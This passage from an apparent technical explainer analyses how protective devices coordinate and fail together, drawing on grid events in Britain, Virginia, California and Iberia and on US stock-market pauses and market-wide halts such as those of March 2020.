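ESO was holding enough reserve to cover the loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single source. The small generators that tripped at 16:52:34 had older protection meant to detect when a local network was cut off from the grid. It tripped if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz/s. The first 1,131 MW lost was about 3.9% of the roughly 29,000 MW demand, so by the frequency equation, the fall would have stayed below 0.125 Hz/s only if H had been above about 7.8 s. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator,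 these generators tripped unnecessarily, since their networks were still connected.

The reserves were nearly enough anyway. The frequency had climbed back to 49.2 Hz when the gas turbine tripped, and no more reserve was available. At 49 Hz, some small generators and customers disconnected themselves, for a net loss of about 200 MW. ESO hadn't expected any protection to act at that frequency. The generators' settings in effect created a stage above the official first one, which made the shortfall worse. The running total in the table excludes this loss, but Ofgem includes it and puts the total at 1,990 MW or more before the first block disconnected.

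The block stopped the fall even though it disconnected only 931 MW by ESO's count, or 3.2% of demand instead of the planned 5%. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 s. The final fall from 49.2 to 48.8 Hz had taken about 18 s, an average of roughly 0.02 Hz/s. At that rate, the frequency drops only 0.004 Hz during a 0.2 s delay, so there was no risk of over-shedding.

About 1.15 million customers lost supply, and all had it back within 45 minutes. Because load is shed regardless of location, these customers had no particular connection to the lightning strike or the lost generators. They included Newcastle airport, two hospitals and the railway line serving the Wirral, near Liverpool.

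Much of the disruption came from protection outside the load-shedding scheme. On-board settings shut down 29 trains around London when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 of them needed a technician to restart them. Rail operators cancelled 371 services. Ofgem traces the settings to an interpretation of the railway standards, which give 47 Hz as the lower limit of the supply but require normal operation only between 49 and 51 Hz.

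Reconnection needs coordinating too. Two local networks in southern and eastern England reconnected customers before ESO told them to, which Ofgem says could have jeopardised the recovery. Restoring that load early would have used up the margin that the block had created. The owners of the two networks agreed to pay £1.5 million, and the operators of Hornsea and Little Barford £4.5 million each.

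### When a disconnected feeder was helping

By Ofgem's figures, the local networks disconnected 892 MW of net demand (demand minus local generation), but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, for reasons that still needed explaining. Solar panels on the disconnected feeders wouldn't account for this loss by themselves if the networks had calculated net demand correctly. Current±'s *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford*, a trade press account of Ofgem's findings, puts the total loss of small generation that afternoon at 1,300 to 1,500 MW, about as much as Hornsea and Little Barford lost together.

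Rooftop solar can make a load-shedding block less effective. Suppose the customers on a feeder use 10 MW and their solar panels produce 4 MW. Disconnecting the feeder usually shuts down the panels as well, so the grid gains only 6 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW on a sunny, mild afternoon, the feeder is exporting 2 MW, and disconnecting it increases the shortfall by 2 MW.

In the earlier example, suppose solar panels on each block's feeders produce power equal to 3% of the load at midday. Shedding each 7% block then reduces the shortfall by only 4% of the load. All four blocks together reduce it by 16%, which doesn't fully cover a 20% shortfall even though every relay has worked as set. The frequency keeps falling until governors or reserves make up the rest or more generators trip.

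A relay that measures the direction of power can leave an exporting feeder connected, but the block then sheds less than planned unless another feeder takes that feeder's place. Planners could also change which feeders are armed during the day, or arm more load than they expect to need. Arming more load would again risk over-shedding at night, when the panels produce nothing and each block sheds its full share.

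### Estimating the shortfall

An adaptive scheme tries to match the amount it sheds to the shortfall, without waiting for the frequency to pass one set point after another. It measures how fast the frequency is falling and turns the equation round:

ΔP = 2H × rate of fall / f₀

With H = 4 s, a frequency drop of 1.5 Hz/s on a 60 Hz grid means a 20% shortfall, and the scheme can shed that amount at once. In the example with H = 1 s, doing so would have avoided shedding the unnecessary fourth block.

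The estimate is accurate only if the value of H is. A fall of 1.5 Hz/s also fits a shortfall of 5% with H = 1 s, and a scheme that assumed H = 4 s would then shed four times as much load as necessary. H changes through the day as power stations start and stop, so the scheme must get a current value from the grid operator or calculate its own. A fixed scheme needs only the frequency at each relay.

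The rate of fall is also harder to measure than the frequency. It varies from place to place in the first moments, and a relay needs time to average out brief swings, which delays a scheme meant to save time. ESO's analysis of the 2019 event suggests that the rate may have exceeded 0.125 Hz/s in only some parts of the British grid, yet rate-based protection disconnected about 350 MW of generators that should have stayed on.

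An adaptive scheme acting on the first second of that event would also have missed that the reserves were about to stop the fall at 49.1 Hz without disconnecting anyone, and that a gas turbine would trip almost a minute later. The fixed block at 48.8 Hz didn't need to forecast either, because by the time the frequency reached that level, the reserves were already in use and the turbine had tripped.

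## Why do many protective devices sometimes trip together?

Grading orders the devices along one path, but not devices that sit side by side, such as the inverters in a region's solar farms or the backup supplies in its data centres. If these share a signal, a setting or a flaw, a single disturbance may trip many of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode trip. Common-mode trips have four main causes, and large events usually involve more than one.

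| Cause | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | One disturbance reaches every device at about the same time | Voltage dips across northern Virginia, 2024 |
| Identical settings | The devices respond at the same value or after the same count | Data centres that left the grid after three dips, 2024 |
| Shared measurement flaw | Similar devices misread the same waveform in the same way | Solar inverters in California, 2016 |
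| Event faster than the delays | Conditions change before the next stage or an operator can act | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |

The small British generators that tripped in August 2019 had both a signal and a rate-of-change setting in common.

### Virginia's data centres, July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. The line's relays cleared the fault, but the breaker at each end then automatically reclosed three times in case the fault had gone. Each attempt brought the fault back and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal. The times below come from NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

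| Dip | Time since first dip | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 42 ms | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms | End A recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms | End B recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms | End A recloses |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms | End B recloses |

Data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected about 1,500 MW of load from the grid. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which switch the servers to a battery or flywheel when the grid voltage drops. Battery systems normally switch back soon after the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and typically three within a minute switch the site to its backup supply until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third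 dip and didn't return for hours.

The counters worked as set, and the setting makes sense for a single site, because three dips in a minute suggest an unreliable supply and the site has its own generators. But the combined loss of load across sites pushed the frequency up to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. NERC didn't consider either level dangerous, but warned that the same behaviour would matter more as data centres grow.

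Grading between the utility and its customers would have helped, because the reclosing sequence was predictable. No 60-second period in the table contains more than four dips, so a counter set to five would have kept its site on the grid. Extra levels of protection inside the data centres would have made no difference, because each site was responding to a fault outside it.

Two years later, a similar fault led to a larger loss. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia made data centres drop 2,970 MW, according to PJM, the region's grid operator. Losing that load raised the voltage, and the high voltage tripped other data centres, which dropped a further 1,099 MW. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest event of this kind in its history. The line's protection had again worked correctly.

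### The Blue Cut fire, August 2016

A wildfire in southern California caused fifteen faults on high-voltage lines on 16 August 2016. At 11:45, one of them cost the grid 1,178 MW of solar power, although it disconnected no solar farm directly. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) gives rounded figures for three causes:

- About 700 MW tripped because inverters measured a frequency of 57 Hz or less. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.
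- About 450 MW stopped because the voltage fell below the inverters' limit, usually 90% of normal. These inverters stayed connected but paused their output, which took about two minutes to return.
- About 100 MW tripped on excess direct current inside the inverters, for reasons the manufacturers hadn't established.

The fault distorted the voltage waveform, from which the inverters calculated the grid frequency. One cycle lasts 16.67 ms at 60 Hz and 17.54 ms at 57 Hz, so an inverter that timed a single cycle would measure 57 Hz if the distortion stretched that cycle by only 0.9 ms. The inverters then tripped after 10 ms, which is less than one cycle.

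The settings came partly from a misreading of NERC's standard for generators. A table in the standard listed an instantaneous trip at 57 Hz or below, and many manufacturers thought their inverters had to trip there. NERC recommended clarifying that a generator may trip outside the limits but doesn't have to. The inverters operated as set, but many sites had the same hidden failure, of the kind described earlier.

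The fault lasted 2.49 cycles, or about 41 ms, so inverters with a 10 ms delay tripped before the line's protection could clear it. Ordinary time grading would have solved much of the problem. A delay of 0.1 s would probably have let the line's protection clear the fault and the waveform recover first, and the manufacturers proposed adding a delay. It wouldn't have prevented the loss of 450 MW from inverters that paused in response to a real voltage dip.

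Grid operators found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, and NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) covers two more. NERC's investigation of the 2016 event records only the lost output and a small dip in frequency, although Slane and Mate say the event led to cascading failures and a blackout.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

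The Iberian blackout began with high voltage. Voltage rises when a grid has a surplus of reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants held the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but they ran at a fixed power factor, so the amount they absorbed depended on their output, not on the voltage. When less sunshine, a schedule change or a trip cut their output, they absorbed less.

According to Albustami and Taha (2025) in *The Iberian Blackout*, a plant at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it produces. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32, which reduced absorption by about 100 MVAr. The first large trip reduced it by another 165 MVAr.

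The times and losses in the sequence below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Other details come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Generation tripped |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
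| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | – |

The second trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about one second later. Losses among small generators and a rise in demand had already added roughly 525 MW to the shortfall, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the earlier factual report.

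It is harder to tell whether the relays acted correctly in Spain than in Virginia or California. Power Magazine reports that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the required limits, and some tripped with no time delay, so a brief spike was enough to disconnect them. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The Granada transformer tripped with only 417.9 kV on the transmission side. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant's own network, which operators can't always see. Slides by Bialek for EPRG (2026), an energy policy group in Cambridge, list the causes of many small generators' trips as unknown.

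Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but couldn't save the grid. It responds to low frequency, which developed only after high voltage had already disconnected the generators. Disconnecting customers also removed the reactive power they consumed and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage, and EPRG links them to further generator trips. Load shedding, the upper level of protection, therefore added to the high voltage that was tripping the lower level, the generators' own protection.

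Time grading among the plants wouldn't have fixed this, because none of them was backing up another. A delay of a fraction of a second would have let them ride out short spikes, but the underlying voltage was still climbing and had to be lowered. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, were connected, and staff had to switch in the others by hand. The expert panel found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. Its simulations show that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia wouldn't have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe.

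### Requiring devices to ride through

Under a ride-through requirement, a generator or large customer must stay connected when the voltage or frequency leaves its normal range, for a time that depends on the size of the deviation. This restores grading between levels by giving the grid's own protection time to clear the fault first.

For small generators, one table in IEEE 1547, a widely used American standard, sets the minimum time at voltages from 70% to 88% of normal as

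time = 0.7 s + 4 s × (V − 0.7)

where V is the voltage as a fraction of normal. At 80%, the generator must keep supplying power for at least 1.1 s. Below 50%, it must stop within 0.16 s. Slane and Mate note that IEEE 2800, the equivalent for transmission-connected plants, says instead that a plant outside all the defined ranges "may ride through or may trip". The permissive wording avoids the mistake behind the California settings, where manufacturers read a permission as an order.

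*Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* (2026) points out that when a data centre switches to backup power, the grid loses its load even though the servers keep running. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) compares the rules that American grid companies have published or proposed. SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, expects large loads to stay connected indefinitely at 90% to 110% of normal voltage, and for about 0.15 s at about 50%. Dominion, the Virginia utility, requires them to ride through several reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 ms each.

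The Virginia dips were short enough for the SPP curve but deeper than 50%, so a site that met only the SPP rule might still have disconnected from the grid. Dominion's rule addresses the repeated dips that triggered the counters. Neither rule clearly covers a deep dip from a fault that a distance relay clears in its second zone, after about 0.42 s.

Ride-through also shifts some risk from the grid to the customer. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026), computing equipment tends to drop out at 50% to 70% of normal voltage, and designers tune the UPS to protect that equipment first. A site that rides through a dip also keeps drawing nearly constant power, so at 80% voltage it draws about 25% more current, which adds to the strain on a weak grid.

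### Spreading the settings

Ride-through moves the point at which devices trip, but devices with identical settings still trip together once a disturbance passes that point. Varying the settings, by assignment or at random, can turn one large loss into several smaller ones.

If the 1,260 MW that disconnected at the third dip in Virginia had been split equally among counters set to three, four, five and six dips in a minute, about 315 MW would have disconnected at the third dip and another 315 MW at the fourth, five seconds later. The remaining 630 MW would have stayed on the grid.

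The spread of thresholds has to be wide compared with the disturbance. If the sites had instead responded to a single dip, with thresholds spread from 70% to 90% of normal voltage, a drop to 40% would have crossed all of them within milliseconds. The spacing rule for load-shedding blocks sets the same kind of limit.

Spreading out the thresholds can make things worse when each trip strengthens the signal. Suppose ten plants have overvoltage thresholds 1 kV apart, from 435 to 444 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 2 kV. When the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first plant trips and raises it to 437 kV. That trips the next two, and the cascade continues until all ten have tripped. If the thresholds were 3 kV apart, only the first plant would trip. The spacing between thresholds has to be larger than the rise each trip causes.

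If all ten plants had a threshold of 444 kV, none would trip at 435 kV, but all would trip at 444 kV. Raising the lowest thresholds is therefore the better first step against an overvoltage cascade, while spreading the thresholds out suits disturbances that the trips don't worsen. Spain's settings already varied, and the plants that disconnected early made conditions worse for the others.

### Coming back in steps

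Devices that trip together may also reconnect together. The inverters that misread the frequency in 2016 were set by default to wait about five minutes before reconnecting, and about two-thirds of the lost output returned in roughly that time. A quick return of generation usually helps because the grid is short of power. NERC recommended that inverters that pause their output begin restoring it within five seconds.

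Large loads, by contrast, should reconnect gradually. If the 1,260 MW in Virginia had come back in a single step, the effect would have resembled the sudden loss of a large power station. Spread over an hour, the load would have returned at 21 MW a minute, which generators can follow easily. The sites reconnected by hand over several hours without causing significant problems, but NERC recommended that operators write ramp rates into their agreements with large customers. Random waiting times would also spread out the reconnections where nobody coordinates the sites.

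*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) describes a simulated 100 MW data centre that increases its draw from the grid gradually once a disturbance clears. If every site started increasing its draw at the same moment, their demand would still rise together, so operators would also need to stagger the starting times.

### Simulating the whole fleet

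Testing devices one at a time won't reveal a common-mode trip, because each device can pass its own test. To find one, engineers have to simulate many devices on the same grid, including how each trip changes conditions for the rest.

Albustami and Taha developed a method for predicting and preventing successive overvoltage trips. For each possible event, such as a plant tripping or a line being switched on, it calculates the voltage at every relay over the time the relay takes to act, predicts which relays will trip next, and looks for a fast control action that would prevent it. They tested it on four standard networks and on a simulated grid of 2,000 busbars that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' time window. The method requires knowing the relays' settings and what they measure. Where that data is missing, the result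 can be that safety can't be established, which might have been the case for many plants in a grid like Spain's in 2025.

Models of data centres are less complete. Chen, Saber and Kundur (2026), in *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers*, scored the four publicly available detailed models against 41 requirements, and the scores ranged from 13 to 21. All four represented the UPS in detail, but only one included protective relays for the wider site, and none included time-graded coordination between relays. Engineers can use these models to study how one UPS responds, but not how trips would spread through a site.

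Planners who don't know a site's settings need a default. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* describes one in which the load disconnects for the rest of the simulation if the voltage falls below 70% for 20 ms or more. All six dips in Virginia meet that condition, so the simulated data centres would disconnect at the first dip. In the real event, most of the lost load disconnected at the third dip, almost 16 seconds after the first. The default would be useful for estimating the worst loss, but it would not show that the reclosing sequence was a cause.

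### New rules for large computing loads

In 2025 and 2026, US regulators moved from advice towards binding rules. In 2025, NERC sent the industry a formal recommendation on how to study, connect and operate large loads. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* gives 28 January 2026 as the deadline for responses. That month, NERC (2026) announced a review of cryptocurrency mines that had dropped load during normally cleared faults. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that in March NERC filed an action plan with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards.

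FERC then made the timetable compulsory. Its 16 July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), requires NERC to file one or more standards for these loads by 31 December 2026. NERC must also propose criteria for deciding which data centres and similar sites have to register with it, according to FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) notes that NERC had already proposed the same date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timeline could provide.

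The record loss in Virginia came six days after the order. Yet the first standards won't include minimum ride-through requirements for voltage or frequency. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, and until then individual grid companies set the limits. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was still developing its ride-through rules in August 2026, according to *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026).

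The rules for inverters took longer. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019, but Slane and Mate listed NERC's mandatory standard, PRC-029-1, as not yet enforceable in early 2026, more than nine years after the Blue Cut fire. A similar delay would matter for data centres because many large sites are connecting now. David Souder, PJM's executive director of system operations, said after the July event that the requirements need to be in place before the load joins the grid.

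## How do single-stock pauses and market-wide halts fit together?

US share trading has two layers of automatic stops. A single-stock pause halts one security for five minutes after its price reaches a band. A market-wide halt stops all US share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% from its previous close. Exchanges often call both of them circuit breakers, after the electrical switch. They differ in scope, like a plug fuse and a main fuse, but they also have different triggers, since the pause depends on the price of one security and the halt depends on the index.

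### The pause in one security

Single-stock pauses follow the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which bars trades outside a band around a reference price. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, a set of slides by the finance researcher Moise, explains that the reference price is normally the average trade price over the previous five minutes. It changes only when a newly calculated average differs from it by at least 1%.

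The width of the band depends on the security's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, along with some heavily traded funds. Tier 2 contains the rest.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is smaller | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is smaller |

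The bands double in the last 25 minutes of trading, except for Tier 2 securities above $3.

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $100, so it can trade between $95 and $105. If the lowest asking price drops to $95, the stock enters a limit state, in which it can still trade at $95 but no lower. If buyers take up those offers within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. If they don't, trading pauses for five minutes and then reopens with an auction. In relay terms, the price band is the pickup and the 15 seconds are the delay, which gives a brief shortage of buyers time to pass.

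Sometimes the delay never starts because the stock is in a straddle state, where one quote is outside the band but the stock isn't in a limit state, for instance when the best bid is $94 and the lowest offer is $96. A straddle state can last indefinitely.

Because the reference price follows the market, the band responds mainly to the speed of a fall. A stock that slid steadily from $100 to $80 over an hour would stay within about 2% of its reference price and never pause.

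### The halt for the whole market

The market-wide halt depends on how far the market has fallen that day, however slowly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, sets out the rules.

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
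| 7% (Level 1) | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. The latest possible 15-minute halt ends at about 3:40 p.m., 20 minutes before the 4:00 p.m. close.

The S&P 500 closed at 7,688.62 on 4 November 2026, so the halt thresholds for 5 November were about 7,150, 6,689 and 6,151. A sell-off in AI-related shares that day took the index down 4.4% to 7,353.73, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). It closed about 200 points above the first threshold. The chip maker AMD fell 17.3%, more than three times the width of its 5% band, but trading in it would have paused only if part of that fall had come quickly. The index also fell nearly 6% on 4 April 2025 without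 reaching the 7% threshold, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026).

### Why exchanges added the inner layer

Exchanges adopted the market-wide halt first, in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen 22.6% in one day. They widened its thresholds after two halts in 1997 that many thought unnecessary, and by 2010 the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow.

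In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Share trading continued because the fall never reached the 10% trigger for a Level 1 market-wide halt. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because the rules then allowed no Level 1 halt after 2:30 p.m.

Some individual shares did far worse than the index. The Working Group reports that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, while the rest fell further, some to one cent. A market-wide trigger would be unlikely to catch such falls at any threshold, because a stock that makes up 0.1% of an index lowers it by only about 0.1% when it falls to a penny.

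A narrower safeguard did act that afternoon. At about 2:45 p.m., the Chicago futures exchange CME automatically paused trading in its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. Prices rebounded soon afterwards, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the rebound.

US exchanges then introduced pauses for single stocks. In the first version, a 10% move within five minutes triggered a five-minute pause. According to Moise, this version halted large stocks too often, allowed erroneous trades to trigger halts, and had poor reopening auctions. One mistaken order far from the market price could stop trading in a sound company.

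Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace that version in 2013. It responds to quotes instead of completed trades, and its price band prevents trades at absurd prices. In the same round of reforms, the exchanges switched the market-wide halt from the Dow to the S&P 500, lowered its thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes, and moved the cut-off from 2:30 to 3:25 p.m.

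### Many pauses and no halt

Single-stock pauses, the inner layer, trigger far more often than market-wide halts, the outer layer. Moise studied pauses from January to April 2020, which had 83 trading days, and counted each paused security once per day. She found 311 cases in Tier 1 and 2,539 in Tier 2, an average of about 34 a day. The market-wide halt triggered on four of those days.

The price turned back towards its earlier level after 76% of the Tier 1 pauses and 79% of the Tier 2 pauses. Moise interprets a reversal as a sign that the market had briefly run short of buyers or sellers, and continued movement in the same direction as a sign of real news. Most pauses therefore seem to have dealt with the kind of temporary shortage that the 15-second limit state was meant to absorb. These shortages resemble the temporary faults that make a recloser open on an overhead line, though a recloser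 usually restores supply in much less than five minutes.

Single-stock pauses can also disrupt the pricing of funds that hold those stocks. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of securities that trades as one share, and the best known, SPY, tracks the S&P 500. Traders keep the fund's price in line with the stocks it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of those stocks pause, SPY keeps trading, but traders can't buy or sell the paused stocks to complete the trade.

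Suppose a tenth of a fund's holdings by value have paused after falling 5%, and traders believe those stocks are worth 20% less than before the fall. The fund may then trade about 1.5% below its calculated value, even if its other holdings are accurately priced. When the paused stocks resume trading, the fund's price may jump.

Moise cites the mini flash crash of 24 August 2015 as a case where halts in individual stocks may have disrupted this trading. The market-wide halt did not trigger that day. Judging by the Working Group's figures, the S&P 500 never fell as much as 6%.

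Moise also found that price jumps in SPY were larger on days when more S&P 500 stocks paused. But turbulent markets produce both jumps and pauses. When she controlled for the VIX, a measure of expected volatility, the estimated effect of each pause shrank by about 70% but remained statistically significant.

A paused stock distorts the index too, because the index keeps using the stock's last traded price. Suppose stocks that make up 10% of the S&P 500 pause after falling 5%, but buyers would now pay 15% less than the previous close. If the rest of the index is down 7%, the index's total fall depends on which of these prices is used for the paused stocks, as shown below.

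| Price used for the paused stocks | Calculation | Fall in the index | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last trade, down 5% | 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 5% | 6.8% | No |
| What buyers would pay, down 15% | 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 15% | 7.8% | Level 1 |

The pauses would therefore keep the market-wide halt from triggering, though no one intended this. A blocking signal between relays has a similar effect, but engineers install it deliberately and leave a slower stage running as backup.

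This distortion is probably small on most days because large companies seldom pause. Only three of the 101 pauses that the Working Group examined from 9 and 12 March 2020 were in S&P 500 stocks, which it gives as a reason to prefer the S&P 500 to a wider index. After 24 August 2015, the company that calculates the index also began to use prices from all exchanges, which makes stale prices less likely.

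### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt in its current form first triggered during the market panic at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were four halts, all at Level 1.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 stocks already paused | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 3 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 0 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
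| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 0 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 series of share options. The S&P 500 is recalculated every second, and when it crosses a threshold, the central data feeds that combine prices from all exchanges send a message. Each stock's primary exchange, where it is listed, then halts the stock and sends a second message so that the other exchanges stop too. This process takes a fraction of a second. Connault (2020), in a blog post for the exchange IEX, found a 100-share trade in eBay on one exchange more than 60 milliseconds after the primary exchange had halted the stock.

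Measuring the fall took much longer than sending the messages. Until a stock first trades in the morning, the index uses its previous closing price. On 9 March, SPY was already down more than 7% at about 9:10 a.m., before the market opened. The index was down 3.6% at 9:30:01 and 5.6% two seconds later, when only 200 of its 369 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had traded. That exchange opens its stocks partly by hand, which can take several minutes. Connault estimates that an index based on current prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before it was actually triggered.

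The market-wide trigger also relies on a single calculation of the S&P 500, which the index's provider runs in three data centres. The Working Group still called it a single point of failure because it had no completely independent backup. Running the same method in three places protects against a power cut but not against an error in the method. Relays that share a wrong setting have the same weakness. The provider said it would set up a separate calculation with another organisation.

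### Futures and shares out of step

Futures on the S&P 500 are contracts to trade the value of the index at a later date. They trade overnight, when most share trading has stopped, so investors use them to judge where shares will open. In March 2020, their overnight price limit was 5%, while the first threshold for a market-wide halt in shares was 7%.

Before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March, the futures fell 5%, the most their limit allowed, while SPY kept trading below that level. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the large trading firm Optiver, reports a gap of more than 2% between the two and says the futures dropped to match SPY each time the limit lifted. Investors therefore lost their most heavily traded guide just when they needed to know whether shares would open 7% down. Optiver profits from uninterrupted trading, but the exchanges' own task force, which included CME, also concluded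 that the 5% limit hid prices at a critical time.

Futures trading also stopped late. CME didn't subscribe to the data feeds that carried the halt messages, so its staff listened to a conference call between the exchanges and halted the futures by hand, about a minute after each threshold was crossed. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts on CME in those gaps. Options exchanges had a smaller timing problem and cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts.

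On 12 October 2020, CME widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7% and began reopening the main share-index futures 10 minutes into a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, five minutes before shares can resume. These changes aligned the thresholds and reopening times but didn't address the manual halt.

The alignment covers only falls, because rises do not trigger a market-wide halt in share trading. On 23 November 2026, futures on the Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology companies, hit their 7% upper limit at about 9:20 a.m., according to *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. The trigger was news that the chip maker Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive. Share trading opened ten minutes later with no market-wide restriction, and the S&P 500 gained 5.3% that day.

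### Which layer has to come back first?

Under the current rules, a halt that started at 12:56:17 p.m., as on 18 March 2020, would end in this order:

1. At 1:06:17 p.m., the main share-index futures resume.
2. From 1:11:17 p.m., the primary exchange for each stock holds a reopening auction.
3. The data feeds publish a new price band for the stock.
4. Other exchanges resume trading in that stock.

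The last two steps make the outer layer's reset depend on the inner layer. The 2012 rules let other exchanges reopen after 15 minutes even if the primary exchange hadn't. Most, if not all, of those other exchanges have since adopted rules that require a price band before they reopen. Without that requirement, a stock could trade without its own protection just after the whole market had stopped, like a power line reconnected before its relays were working.

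The drawback is that each stock depends on its primary exchange to reopen. If that exchange couldn't hold its auctions, its stocks would stay closed everywhere, even after the market-wide halt ended. In March 2020 this caused only short delays. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and on 9 March the last one resumed trading at 10:03:44 a.m.

Further price moves then triggered single-stock pauses. Most were for price rises, because the market usually rebounded at first. Pauses were most common on 16 March, when the halt had come one second after the opening and most S&P 500 stocks hadn't yet held an opening auction. Among exchange-traded funds, pauses were more likely where the exchange didn't extend its reopening auction when the price was outside set limits. Nasdaq has since adopted such extensions.

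The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, citing steadier prices after trading resumed. That evidence is fairly weak because prices often settle after the first minutes of trading, and nobody can observe what those four days would have been like without a halt. The S&P 500 also fell further after each one. The Working Group was assessing rules that its members ran or traded under, although Connault, who works for a smaller exchange, also found that trading stopped and resumed in an orderly way.

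### Selectivity or only scope?

A single-stock pause is selective in that it stops only the stock whose price has moved too fast. The two layers together aren't selective, because the market-wide halt doesn't depend on whether any pause has failed.

No grading margin separates single-stock pauses from market-wide halts, so a pause may not have time to finish before a halt begins. In March 2020, only four S&P 500 stocks in total had paused before the four market-wide halts. A limit state and pause together take at least five minutes and 15 seconds, and on 9 and 16 March the market halted sooner than that after opening.

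On a power line, that would be a coordination error. But in a market-wide fall there may be no single faulty stock to disconnect, so the 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds are more like load-shedding blocks. Customers cut off by load shedding stay disconnected until the grid recovers, though, while share trading resumes 15 minutes after a 7% or 13% halt, whether or not prices have recovered.

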